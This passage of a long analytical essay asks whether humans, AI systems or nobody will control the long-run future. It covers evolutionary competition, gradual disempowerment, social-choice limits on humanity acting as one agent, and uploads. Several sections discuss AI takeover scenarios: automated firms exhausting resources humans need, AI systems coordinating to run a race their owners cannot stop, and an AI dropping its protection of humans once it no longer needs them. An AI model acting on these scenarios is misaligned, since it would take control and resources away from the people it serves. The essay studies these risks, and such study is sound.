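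The branch would be almost empty without the word "organised", because everyone acting together could nearly always have done something else. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, tried to prevent overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for the spots. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. Before this rota made them a group that could decide, the same people with the same boats could have saved the fish if they had all held back, but they had no reliable way to make that happen.

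### Evolutionary futures

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must be persistently and significantly different from how it would have been if the previously dominant actors could have chosen its course. Bargains don't count, even if they satisfy no one completely. Neither does competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad.

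Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than foraging, so farming societies could support more people, and they tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Foragers had to move, die or start farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it.

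Others had applied this reasoning to the far future. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition among digital minds might favour those that did nothing but work. Play and humour could disappear, and so could consciousness if it gave no advantage. Assadi takes another example from a 1998 paper by Robin Hanson about settling space. Settlers who used their resources only to make more settlers would gradually outcompete the rest, until the universe was full of agents whose main goal was to copy themselves.

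Evolutionary futures overlap with the nobody branch but aren't the same thing.

| | An organised agent can settle the question | No organised agent can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result is what earlier actors would have chosen | Humans choose it, or a steward chooses it for them | Competition happens to favour what they wanted |
| Almost none of them would have chosen the result | Competition changes what AI systems value, and one system then defeats the rest | The race case |

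Both cells in the right-hand column belong in the nobody branch, but only the lower one is an evolutionary future. The lower left cell is also an evolutionary future, but it belongs in the AI branch because someone is in control by the end. The nobody branch also includes worlds where competition played little part, such as one where an accident kills everyone.

### How a small advantage spreads

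Competition can transform a world even when the advantage is too small for anyone to notice. Suppose one group in a million adopts a new practice, and groups that follow it grow 1 per cent faster each year than groups that don't. If x₀ is the starting share of the population that follows the practice and xₜ is its share after t years, then:

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0} \times 1.01^t$$

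| Years | Share that follows the practice |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,388 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% |

The practice covers less than 1 per cent of the population for more than 900 years, and an observer would probably ignore it during that time. It reaches half the population after about 1,400 years, or after only about 145 years if its advantage is 10 per cent a year. Nobody has to want this result or persuade anyone else to adopt the practice.

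The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same, which has rarely been true in recent history. If new technology had made the practice useless after 200 years, it would have reached only about seven groups in a million. Assadi suggests that rapid change is one reason why choice and imitation now seem to matter more than selection. If technological progress slows down, selection may have time to work again. Modern people also have far more wealth than they need to survive, so they can keep habits that put them at a disadvantage. He warns that this may not last either, if populations grow until there is little to spare.

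### What could stop it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban the practice, or tax it enough to cancel its 1 per cent advantage. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He argues that such an agency could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent ones, though it could also be a bad one. A world government would also have to last, and Assadi points out that even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left to support life.

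**Strong coordination** could have the same effect without a government. Countries worked together to limit the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although no world authority could force them to. The fishers of Alanya did something similar on a much smaller scale.

The third condition is a **strong defensive advantage**. If a community can't be conquered, it can keep an uncompetitive way of life for as long as it likes. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so nobody in one group will be able to attack another. But people who wanted this protection might first have to compete hard for a very long time and still remember what they were competing for.

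Whoever runs a world government may control the whole world's future. If territory is much easier to defend than to attack, each community controls its own territory, and perhaps nobody controls the overall outcome. Local control might be enough for people who care only about how their own community lives.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition could cause humans to lose their influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. If AI replaced that work and thought, the institutions would no longer depend on people, and people's votes and purchases would probably have less influence too.

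American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money by working, and businesses make what those people will buy. If AI did the work, then by default much less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that kept humans closely involved in its decisions might also lose to firms that didn't. Some of the damage could come early, because people who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to learn it.

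An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, which has been a natural safeguard for cultures. If AI systems could sustain and spread such an ideology, it could do far more harm to humans and still survive.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and respond less to them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same. If machines also replaced its police and soldiers, there would be no human police or soldiers to refuse its orders.

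*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can shift the burden onto the healthy one. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the government for everything at the same time as it stopped relying on them.

Gradual loss of control could happen while each AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents. If none of those agents could determine the outcome, it would count as one that nobody controls.

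### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules about AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different.

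I think he is right that a smooth slide is unlikely. But resistance has to succeed to prevent the slide, and he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect, so resistance would probably work best early on.

Differences between regions might not help either, because selection can favour some regions over others. Suppose nine-tenths of the world economy restricts AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the remaining tenth doesn't and grows by 7 per cent. The unrestricted part would make up half of the world economy after about 46 years. The restricted regions could use those years to negotiate a treaty or impose sanctions, but they would then be relying on coordination rather than on regional differences.

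Another reply is that people can deal with the problem through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies through which AI agents would act, and considers the objection that these companies would accumulate resources and disempower humanity. It answers that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. They could, for instance, keep AI out of critical sectors or let an AI-run company grow only if it had a good record. This is a good reason to act while voting is still effective, but it doesn't rebut the gradual disempowerment argument that voting won't always be effective.

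Optimists also point out that AI might make the economy so large that humans would need only a tiny part of it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) answers that growth gives an AI that doesn't care about humans no reason to let them have even that. In its model, the law protects humans only while the AI's losses from going without their help and from conflict add up to more than the share of resources humans need. Suppose humans need 5 per cent of all resources, and the AI would lose 3 per cent without their help and 4 per cent in a conflict. Its total loss would be 7 per cent, so humans are safe. Once the AI no longer needs their help, it would lose only 4 per cent, which is less than the share humans need, so they are no longer safe.

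This model treats the AI as a single party that wants things and can take them. A world where such an AI took what humans needed would probably belong in the AI branch. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more distinctive claim that people could lose just as much when there is no such party to bargain with.

### Could deliberate steering take over?

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas think the future may eventually be chosen, although Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *The Choice Transition*, they describe history as a series of forces. Physics came first, then biological evolution, then culture, and each gave rise to the next without foresight. They call a possible new force "deliberate steering", which means working towards large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how other forces will develop.

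Deliberate steering is still weak because major actors can't see far enough ahead, don't coordinate well, and may not care enough about the overall outcome. AI could strengthen it by improving foresight and coordination, or by concentrating power in fewer hands. If steering ever became the dominant force, it would probably stay dominant, because the people steering could block any new force they didn't endorse. Evolution involves no planning, so it could not prevent culture from overtaking it.

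Steering the long-run future doesn't require a single ruler. Many groups with different aims could do it together if they could foresee unwanted developments and agree to prevent them. AI systems could also do it, with or without human consent. The argument therefore gives us a reason to expect outcomes that nobody controls to become less likely over time, but not to expect humans to be in control.

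The weak point is the period before steering becomes dominant. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas discuss whether AI businesses might compete so fiercely that anyone who spends resources on broader aims falls behind. They tend to think that the people or systems these businesses serve could still reach an agreement eventually. But a civilisation might first lock in its own lack of coordination, for example by scattering across space. Assadi adds that competition can change what the actors value. If steering began only after ten thousand years of competition, those in charge might freely choose a future that today's humans would hate.

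### Is the course already fixed?

Technological determinists deny that steering can achieve much. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley rather than a ship with a captain. Barriers may delay the water, but it will still reach the valley floor. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it does, and that these will include AI that fully replaces human labour.

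Inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Isolated societies have also developed similar institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, much as Spain did.

Coincidences like these show that individual inventors have little control. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. The coincidences don't show whether an organised group of governments could have stopped it, because no such group tried. The evidence fits at least as well with outcomes that are open but that nobody can control as with outcomes that are fixed.

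Attempts to stop a technology are better evidence. Assadi suggests that countries may have chosen to make themselves less competitive by limiting nuclear energy. Barnett and colleagues reply that such limits are easy to accept when coal and gas do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test, since nothing else could replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They accept that the worldwide restraint on human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that a single generation of restraint shows little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage.

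This is a serious argument about AI, which could give its users a large advantage quickly. The success with CFCs doesn't refute it, because industry could find substitutes for those too. But even if competition forces everyone to build a technology, they may still be able to choose how to use it. Countries that built nuclear weapons have not used them in war since 1945, and they hold far fewer than at the height of the Cold War. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

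The same list of technologies is also compatible with very different futures. Spain and the Aztecs had a lot in common, but which one conquered the other mattered enormously to the people of Mexico. Full automation would likewise leave open who owned the machines and whether humans survived. If every one of these questions had only one possible answer, nobody would control the long-run future in any world, just as nobody controls the sunrise. Barnett and colleagues don't establish that every one of them does.

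### The race case

In the race case, rival organisations owned by humans and run by AI systems arrive at a world none of them wanted. Andrew Critch tells a similar story, one of several, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Automated companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow what the companies do or stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to live, such as drinkable water. Critch emphasises that the process doesn't depend on any particular company, because if one dropped out, others would take over its role.

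If nine of ten equal-sized firms leave all important decisions to AI, and the tenth keeps humans in charge and grows 1 percentage point more slowly each year, the tenth firm's share of the market falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent after a century. After five centuries it is less than 0.1 per cent. Its owners' control over their own firm doesn't let them decide whether the competition continues.

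The ten owners could together stop the race if they had a treaty that each could be relied on to keep. If they could make one but preferred not to, humans would be in control. But these owners don't want the world they are heading for and get it anyway, which strongly suggests that they can't make such a treaty.

This world belongs in the AI branch only if the AI systems could act together. They would be in control if they could reliably end the race and let it run because it suited them, provided the owners couldn't overrule them. If each system could only help its own firm keep up, nobody would be in control, even though AI systems make nearly all the decisions. Humanity didn't control the spread of farming either, though humans made all the decisions.

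We don't know how well such systems would coordinate. Some futurists expect them to coordinate easily, by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they have to keep their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if advanced systems resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be no easier for them to read or rewrite than our brains are for us.

Rival firms might run copies of the same AI system. The copies wouldn't necessarily be one agent, because each might want only its own firm to win. But if they all wanted the same thing for the world, they would have little to bargain over and might be able to end the race as soon as they recognised one another. The two cases could look identical for as long as the copies had no reason to end the race.

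## Can humanity as a whole hold control?

Humanity can control its future only if eight billion people can decide and act together despite wanting different things. Copies of one AI system, by contrast, might act as a single agent if they all had the same goals.

### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system that has beliefs and preferences and acts on its beliefs to satisfy its preferences. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) explains how groups can meet this definition. A company can believe that its market is shrinking, prefer to survive, and close a factory as a result. A court or a well-run state can also be an agent. The passengers in an underground carriage usually aren't one, but could become one if the train broke down and they organised themselves to get out.

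At first, the passengers lack a set of rules, procedures and conventions for making decisions and carrying them out. Groups can have more or less of this structure. List and Koenig-Archibugi place the European Union somewhere between a well-ordered state and a collection of people with no government.

A group also has to keep its attitudes consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it votes in September against cutting other spending, it can't carry out all three policies without borrowing, even though a majority of its members supported each one.

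### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to deploy an AI system. All three agree that they should deploy it if and only if it is both safe and needed.

| | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Deploy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. A majority thinks the system is safe and a majority thinks it is needed, so the committee's own rule requires deploying it, but the committee votes not to. This happens because different people make up the two majorities. Ann and Ben think the system is safe, Ann and Cara think it is needed, and only Ann thinks both, so only she votes to deploy it.

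Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit also give a more extreme example, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of these claims, so they all oppose the purchase.

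List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another procedure doesn't solve the problem. No procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent views that the members might hold;
- treat all members alike;
- treat all questions alike;
- always produce answers that are complete, consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

### Ways out, and what each gives up

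A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these four things.

| Way out | What the group gives up | What the committee does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Treating all questions alike | Deploys the system |
| Let one member decide | Treating all members alike | Whatever that member thinks best |
| Require more than a two-thirds majority | An answer to every question | Reaches no decision |
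| Discuss the matter until views converge | A procedure that works for any combination of views | Depends on who changes their mind |

If the committee votes on the premises, it deploys the system even though two of its three members object. People may also disagree about which questions are the premises. Someone might be more sure that deployment is a bad idea than about whether the system is safe or whether it is needed, and so reason backwards from the conclusion. In this example, whoever chooses between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion decides whether the committee deploys the system.

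**Letting one member decide** could be limited to cases where majority views conflict with each other. List and Pettit compare this to a company whose directors keep its policies consistent, although its shareholders can still revolt. The more often such conflicts arise, the closer the group comes to being controlled by one person.

**Requiring a large enough majority** prevents contradictions. If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three judgments, then fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the three judgments must be too. But in our committee, exactly two-thirds accept each premise and exactly two-thirds oppose deployment, so the committee would decide nothing under this rule. The required majority also rises with the number of connected questions. For 100 questions it is more than 99 per cent, which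 humanity would almost never reach.

**Convergence** doesn't require everyone to agree. It is enough if the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. Suppose Cara comes to think that the system isn't needed. They can then line up as Ann, Ben, Cara, and the majority's answers are the same as Ben's: the system is safe, but it isn't needed and they shouldn't deploy it. Discussion might bring about such an order, but nothing guarantees it.

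A group could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to accept what follows from its own views. List and Pettit think neither option is really feasible.

The theorem doesn't show that groups can't be agents, since companies, courts and states act despite it. But it makes "what humanity wants" harder to define. If two reasonable procedures would give opposite answers and humanity hasn't adopted either, there may be no fact about which answer it wants.

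### Could there be a global people?

List and Koenig-Archibugi ask whether humanity could be a "demos", or people, in the sense that democracy requires. They define a demos as a collection of individuals who meet an appropriate test of membership and could be organised democratically to function like a state, even if they aren't organised that way yet.

Two possible tests of whether someone belongs to a people are whether a decision affects them and whether they share an identity with the other members. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the first test gives us good reason to consider all of humanity a candidate for being a people on global issues. But a candidate can still be unable to function as a people. Yugoslavia's population couldn't while the country was breaking apart, because its divisions were too deep for any democratic structure to work.

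A population can act as a people only if its collective preferences are consistent. Suppose the world must choose between emissions cuts by every country, cuts by rich countries only, and no cuts. A third of people rank the options in that order. Another third prefer cuts by rich countries only, then no cuts, then cuts by every country. The last third prefer no cuts, then cuts by every country, then cuts by rich countries only. Whichever option the world chose, two-thirds of people would prefer a different one: cuts by every country over cuts by rich countries only, cuts by rich countries only over no cuts, or no cuts over cuts by every country.

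Consistent preferences aren't enough, however. If the second group grew to 51 per cent of the population, its ranking would become the majority's and the circle would disappear. But the other 49 per cent would be just as opposed as before and might refuse to cooperate.

List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore also require internal cohesion. People must agree on some fundamental matters, perhaps including basic rights, but on most issues they need only a shared understanding of what they disagree about. For example, they might all place climate policies on a scale from no cuts to very large cuts, and each like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that majorities then never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that no policy can beat the middle person's favourite in a majority vote. People at either end can recognise that policy as a compromise.

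Their main example of a population moving in this direction is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In the 1990s, one group of states wanted a strong, independent court to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Another wanted a weak court or none, and a third wanted a court under the UN Security Council. The three groups' rankings probably formed a circle like the one in the climate example, so an early vote might have defeated every option. But in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a fairly strong court, with 7 against and 21 abstaining.

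List and Koenig-Archibugi credit this largely to discussion. Supporters of a strong court used few threats or rewards, and most states that hadn't taken a clear position came to agree with them. Campaigners gave small delegations free legal advice and translations. The conference chair also helped by proposing a single package with some concessions.

The example has limits. List and Koenig-Archibugi had to use governments' positions as a stand-in for what their citizens wanted, and they inferred the states' second and third choices from the arguments their representatives made. The treaty also settled just one question about criminal justice, a far easier task than settling the course of civilisation. Still, the negotiations suggest that a population's ability to decide together isn't fixed.

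Chin and colleagues describe humanity today as having no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives, and no deliberately designed way of sensing problems and responding to them. In their account, its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people through culture, markets and competition between ideas. But they also think that humanity can collectively set and reset its goals, and they suggest that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it adopted the Sustainable Development Goals.

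The two accounts are compatible, because humanity might have no central authority today and still be able to create one. They differ over whether goals can belong to humanity before it is organised. If we counted emergent goals as humanity's own, we would attribute control too easily. Farming, for instance, spread through competition between societies, but it would be strange to say that humanity therefore set itself the goal of farming and achieved it. By our working definition, humanity controls a question only if it has some way to choose an answer and could have reliably brought about a different one.

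Whether humanity should organise itself is a further question. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, rejects four versions of the argument that global democracy isn't worth pursuing because there is no global people. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, asks whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. Under an undemocratic world state, humanity might act as one agent while most people had no say in what it did.

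### Did humanity ever have control?

The engineer Edward Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that we can't lose control because we never had it. He calls it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, and he thinks even the engineers who make a technology have less control over it than they believe. He quotes a French philosopher's remark about the fishing boats of Brittany, which builders copied from one another. Badly made boats sank and nobody copied them, so the sea determined which designs lasted. Lee argues that software develops in much the same way, with engineers supplying variations and users and culture determining which survive.

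He is probably right that humanity as a whole has never controlled its long-run future. But it could still lose a great deal.

People who lack control can still have influence, and that influence can shrink. Lee himself believes that we can "nudge" technology through laws and education, as gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. Suppose public pressure can now raise the chance of a safety treaty from 20 to 50 per cent, but a generation later can raise it only from 20 to 21 per cent. The public would have lost nearly all its influence over whether there is a treaty, even though it never controlled the outcome.

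Lee also overlooks what groups smaller than humanity have achieved. The 120 governments that voted for the International Criminal Court had no common authority above them, yet they agreed to create the court after earlier attempts had failed. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and China have not joined. The agreement is therefore evidence that large groups of humans can sometimes control particular questions, but not that humanity controls everything.

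Humanity could also lose its ability to become an agent. Suppose it had a good chance, within a few centuries, of organising itself well enough to choose its long-run course. If next year AI systems made such organisation impossible, humanity would lose that chance without ever having had control.

This ability could also fade slowly. Chin and colleagues worry that AI now filters the ideas from which humanity's goals emerge. They cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change lasted after they switched the feed off. The experiment shows that a feed can affect what people want, which is different from making them unable to decide together. But if feeds gave different groups incompatible ideas of what an issue was about, they would weaken the shared understanding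 that List and Koenig-Archibugi consider necessary. AI might also strengthen that understanding, for example by promoting posts that appeal to people on both sides of a dispute or by helping very large groups deliberate.

### Who are the humans in control?

"Humans are in control" could mean that one person is in control, that an organised group is, or that humanity is acting together.

If **one person** is enough, the human branch includes the loyal-agents case.

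**An organised group**, such as a government, a company or an alliance of states, needs both power and the ability to reach decisions and keep to them. Suppose three generals jointly command every army and AI system, and decide by majority vote. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, a different pair of generals could overturn each decision. Nobody could overrule the three generals, but they wouldn't control the question they were voting on, so on that question their world would belong in the nobody branch. Letting one general choose the order of the votes could solve the problem, but that general might then have control.

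**Humanity acting together** is much more demanding. It requires a democratic structure that includes everyone, though not unanimity. Dahl's conditions for a democratic procedure include political equality, effective opportunities to take part and to understand the issues, and control over the agenda. A worldwide referendum on plans drafted by AI could give everyone an equal vote but no real chance to understand the plans and no control over the agenda. That would be a version of the figurehead case in which all adults, not just officials, approved plans they couldn't judge. If the same 51 per cent of people won every vote for centuries, it would be more accurate to say that an organised group was in control.

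The human branch, as defined at the start, covers worlds where some or all humans are in control, so it includes all three possibilities. If it covered only worlds where humanity acts together, the world of the loyal agents would need its own branch, even though a human clearly rules it.

Forecasters could keep human control as one broad branch and report separate probabilities within it for a single ruler, an organised group and humanity acting together. Two forecasters might both give human control a 50 per cent chance, but one might divide it into 15, 30 and 5 and the other into 1, 9 and 40. They would expect very different lives for most people.

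## Uploads, enhanced people and merged systems: who counts as human

Whether one person, an organised group or all of humanity is in control, a world belongs in the human branch only if those in control are human. So far it has mostly been obvious which actors are human and which are AI systems. It would be less obvious for these four:

- an upload, which is software that reproduces a particular person's brain;
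- a heavily enhanced person, with electronic parts in her brain or redesigned genes;
- a person who makes every decision jointly with an AI system;
- an AI system trained on human data, as today's chatbots are.

### Five criteria

We could require **a living human brain**. This excludes uploads, however closely they resemble the people they came from. It includes someone with a small brain implant, but we would have to decide how much of a brain can be electronic.

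**Psychological continuity** is a looser criterion, under which a mind counts as human if a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects it to someone who was born human.

If **descent from humanity** covers everything people have made, every AI system counts as human and the AI branch is empty. A narrower definition requires a mind to come from particular human minds, by birth or by copying.

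If the test were instead whether a mind has **human-like values**, the steward would count as human because it is kind, and a sufficiently strange dictator wouldn't.

The last criterion is **legal or social recognition**. Under it, a parliament could move a world from the AI branch to the human branch by passing a law, even if the same machines had drafted that law and still made every decision.

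| Criterion | Upload | Heavily enhanced person | Person deciding jointly with an AI | AI trained on human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living human brain | No | Yes, while enough of it remains | Only the person | No |
| Psychological continuity | Yes, if the copy is good enough | Yes, if the changes are gradual | Only the person, unless the two become one mind | No |
| Descent from particular human minds | Yes | Yes | Only the person | No |
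| Human-like values | At first | Perhaps not after many changes | Depends on both | Possibly |
| Recognition | If society grants it | Probably | Only the person, at present | Not at present |

An AI trained on human data differs from an upload, though it might seem to descend from the people who produced the data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by calling a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the processes inside the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

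With enough data, the difference between an upload and a chatbot built from a person's records might shrink. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers considers rebuilding a dead person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony. He thinks a superintelligent AI might get quite close to the original. A reconstruction that close would be much more like an upload than like a chatbot.

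### Is an upload the same person?

Chalmers describes three kinds of theory about what it takes for a person to survive. On a biological theory, a person survives only if their brain or body does, so an upload is someone else. On a psychological theory, the right kind of mental continuity is enough, so an upload could be the same person. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so an upload's identity depends on whether the original brain still exists.

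Suppose a computer scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs a copy. Chalmers calls the two beings BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain is intact, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. A closest-continuer theorist can accept that it would. Another reply is that Dave survives as both, much as he might if surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body.

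Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old parts did. After 100 months, his brain is entirely electronic. It is hard to believe that any one operation killed him, so he seems to have survived them all. If he could also survive the same process over a few hours or a few seconds, perhaps he could survive an instant replacement.

Chalmers finds both arguments suggestive and can't settle the matter, though he leans towards survival and thinks gradual uploading is safest. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a book. One person could then exist in as many copies as a book does. Philosophers in a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites were also divided over whether a person survives when a machine destroys their body and rebuilds it elsewhere from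 new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, compared with 31 per cent for death.

We can sort futures without settling whether DigiDave is the same person as Dave. Children are human even though they are different people from their parents, and DigiDave could likewise be a new human with Dave's memories. If Dave ruled the world and DigiDave took over, a different person might be in charge, but the world could stay in the human branch.

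People also disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers thinks an accurate enough one would be, while others think only living things can be conscious. The answer matters a great deal to whether an upload's life has any value. But our working definition of control doesn't require consciousness, so an unconscious upload could still hold control over the long-run future.

### How far off are uploads?

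Nobody can yet upload a person. Scientists have mapped the brain's complete wiring in only a few small animals. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) describes a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system as the largest brain map to date. The research institute HHMI Janelia and its partners first released the map in October 2025. It includes more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. As of 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, as Zanichelli and colleagues report.

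A working copy of a brain requires more than a wiring map. Days after the fly announcement, a developer connected a simulation of the fly's network to the video game *Doom*, but he had decided which cells would make the character move or shoot, so this was not a digital fly playing a game. To make a faithful copy, scientists also need to know how the neurons behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal.

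Brain simulations are much larger than brain maps. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer. The software generated the individual connections to fit MRI data, which is far too coarse to show them, so the simulation is as big as a human brain but does not copy any particular person's. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports that the physicist Thomas Nowotny drew the same distinction when discussing a similar German project.

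In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation argues that scientists could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate was up to 17 years and billions of dollars. He thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to collect brain data for five years and train a model on it, and noted doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if the plan works, a model trained to match recordings could be a simulation rather than an emulation.

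### An economy of copies

Robin Hanson has studied what might happen once uploads can do most jobs. Suppose an upload earns $100 a day and the computer it runs on rents for $20 a day. Each extra copy then makes a profit of $80 a day, so people keep making copies. This pushes wages down and computer rents up until the two are equal. By then, the wage may be far too low to feed a biological human.

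Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks which uploads would do best in such a market. When everyone earns barely enough to keep running, even slightly more productive uploads can price out the rest. He thinks uploads who don't mind being deleted would have a large advantage, because employers could use them in ways that uploads who wanted to live would resist. An employer could save a worker's state when she was rested and alert, start a copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The employer could also try teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies and keep only the best.

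Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He imagines two countries that could each destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. The threat of retaliation would deter people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could quickly replace its dead from stored copies, so it might regard the losses as routine.

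Competition of this kind might leave a population with what Shulman calls "quite inhuman values", even if no upload changed its mind. If one person in 1,000 was willing to be deleted, and only copies of those people could earn enough to keep running, every remaining upload would share that rare attitude. The population would be very unlike humanity, although each upload would be psychologically continuous with a real person.

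Copying could also keep a superorganism's values stable, because its copies could be reset, much as an institution might reset its AI systems to keep them loyal. Shulman suggests that such copies might cooperate well enough to form a world government, and that humanity should choose and test the first uploads carefully.

His argument assumes that uploads are the cheapest workers, which seemed more natural in 2010 than it does now. If AI systems can do the same jobs for less before anyone builds an upload, the labour market will have little effect on which uploads survive. People might then make uploads mainly to live longer, and competition would do less to favour uploads willing to be deleted.

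### When uploads stop calling themselves human

A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay about solving the alignment problem described a society that gives AI systems full legal rights. Humans thrive, but the AI systems gradually and lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and status. Most of these systems have alien goals, although most humans consider them people. Many humans upload themselves, expand their minds and stop calling themselves human. The commenter asked whether this was an AI takeover and whether it was a bad one.

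Carlsmith replied that he would need to know how much power the uploads had, and whether the alien goals would lead to a future of very low value. He counts a world as an AI takeover if most of the power or resources end up with AI systems that don't directly descend from human minds. Uploads don't count towards that total, whatever they call themselves. If the other AI systems held most of the power, he would call it a takeover and say humans had been disempowered, even if everyone had obeyed the law.

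Carlsmith thought the takeover would be bad if its result was very low in value, or if the AI systems had seriously violated norms of cooperation, for example by using violence. In the commenter's scenario they hadn't, so whether the takeover was bad depends on what their goals lead to. Carlsmith was also open to using the term only for uncooperative takeovers.

Suppose biological humans hold 15 per cent of the power, uploads 45 per cent, and other AI systems 40 per cent. If only living brains count as human, humans hold 15 per cent. Carlsmith's rule counts uploads together with biological humans, which gives them 60 per cent, so there has been no takeover. Two people could therefore agree on all three figures and still disagree about whether AI has taken over. Even 60 per cent isn't control in our sense unless its holders can act together.

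### When a person and an AI decide together

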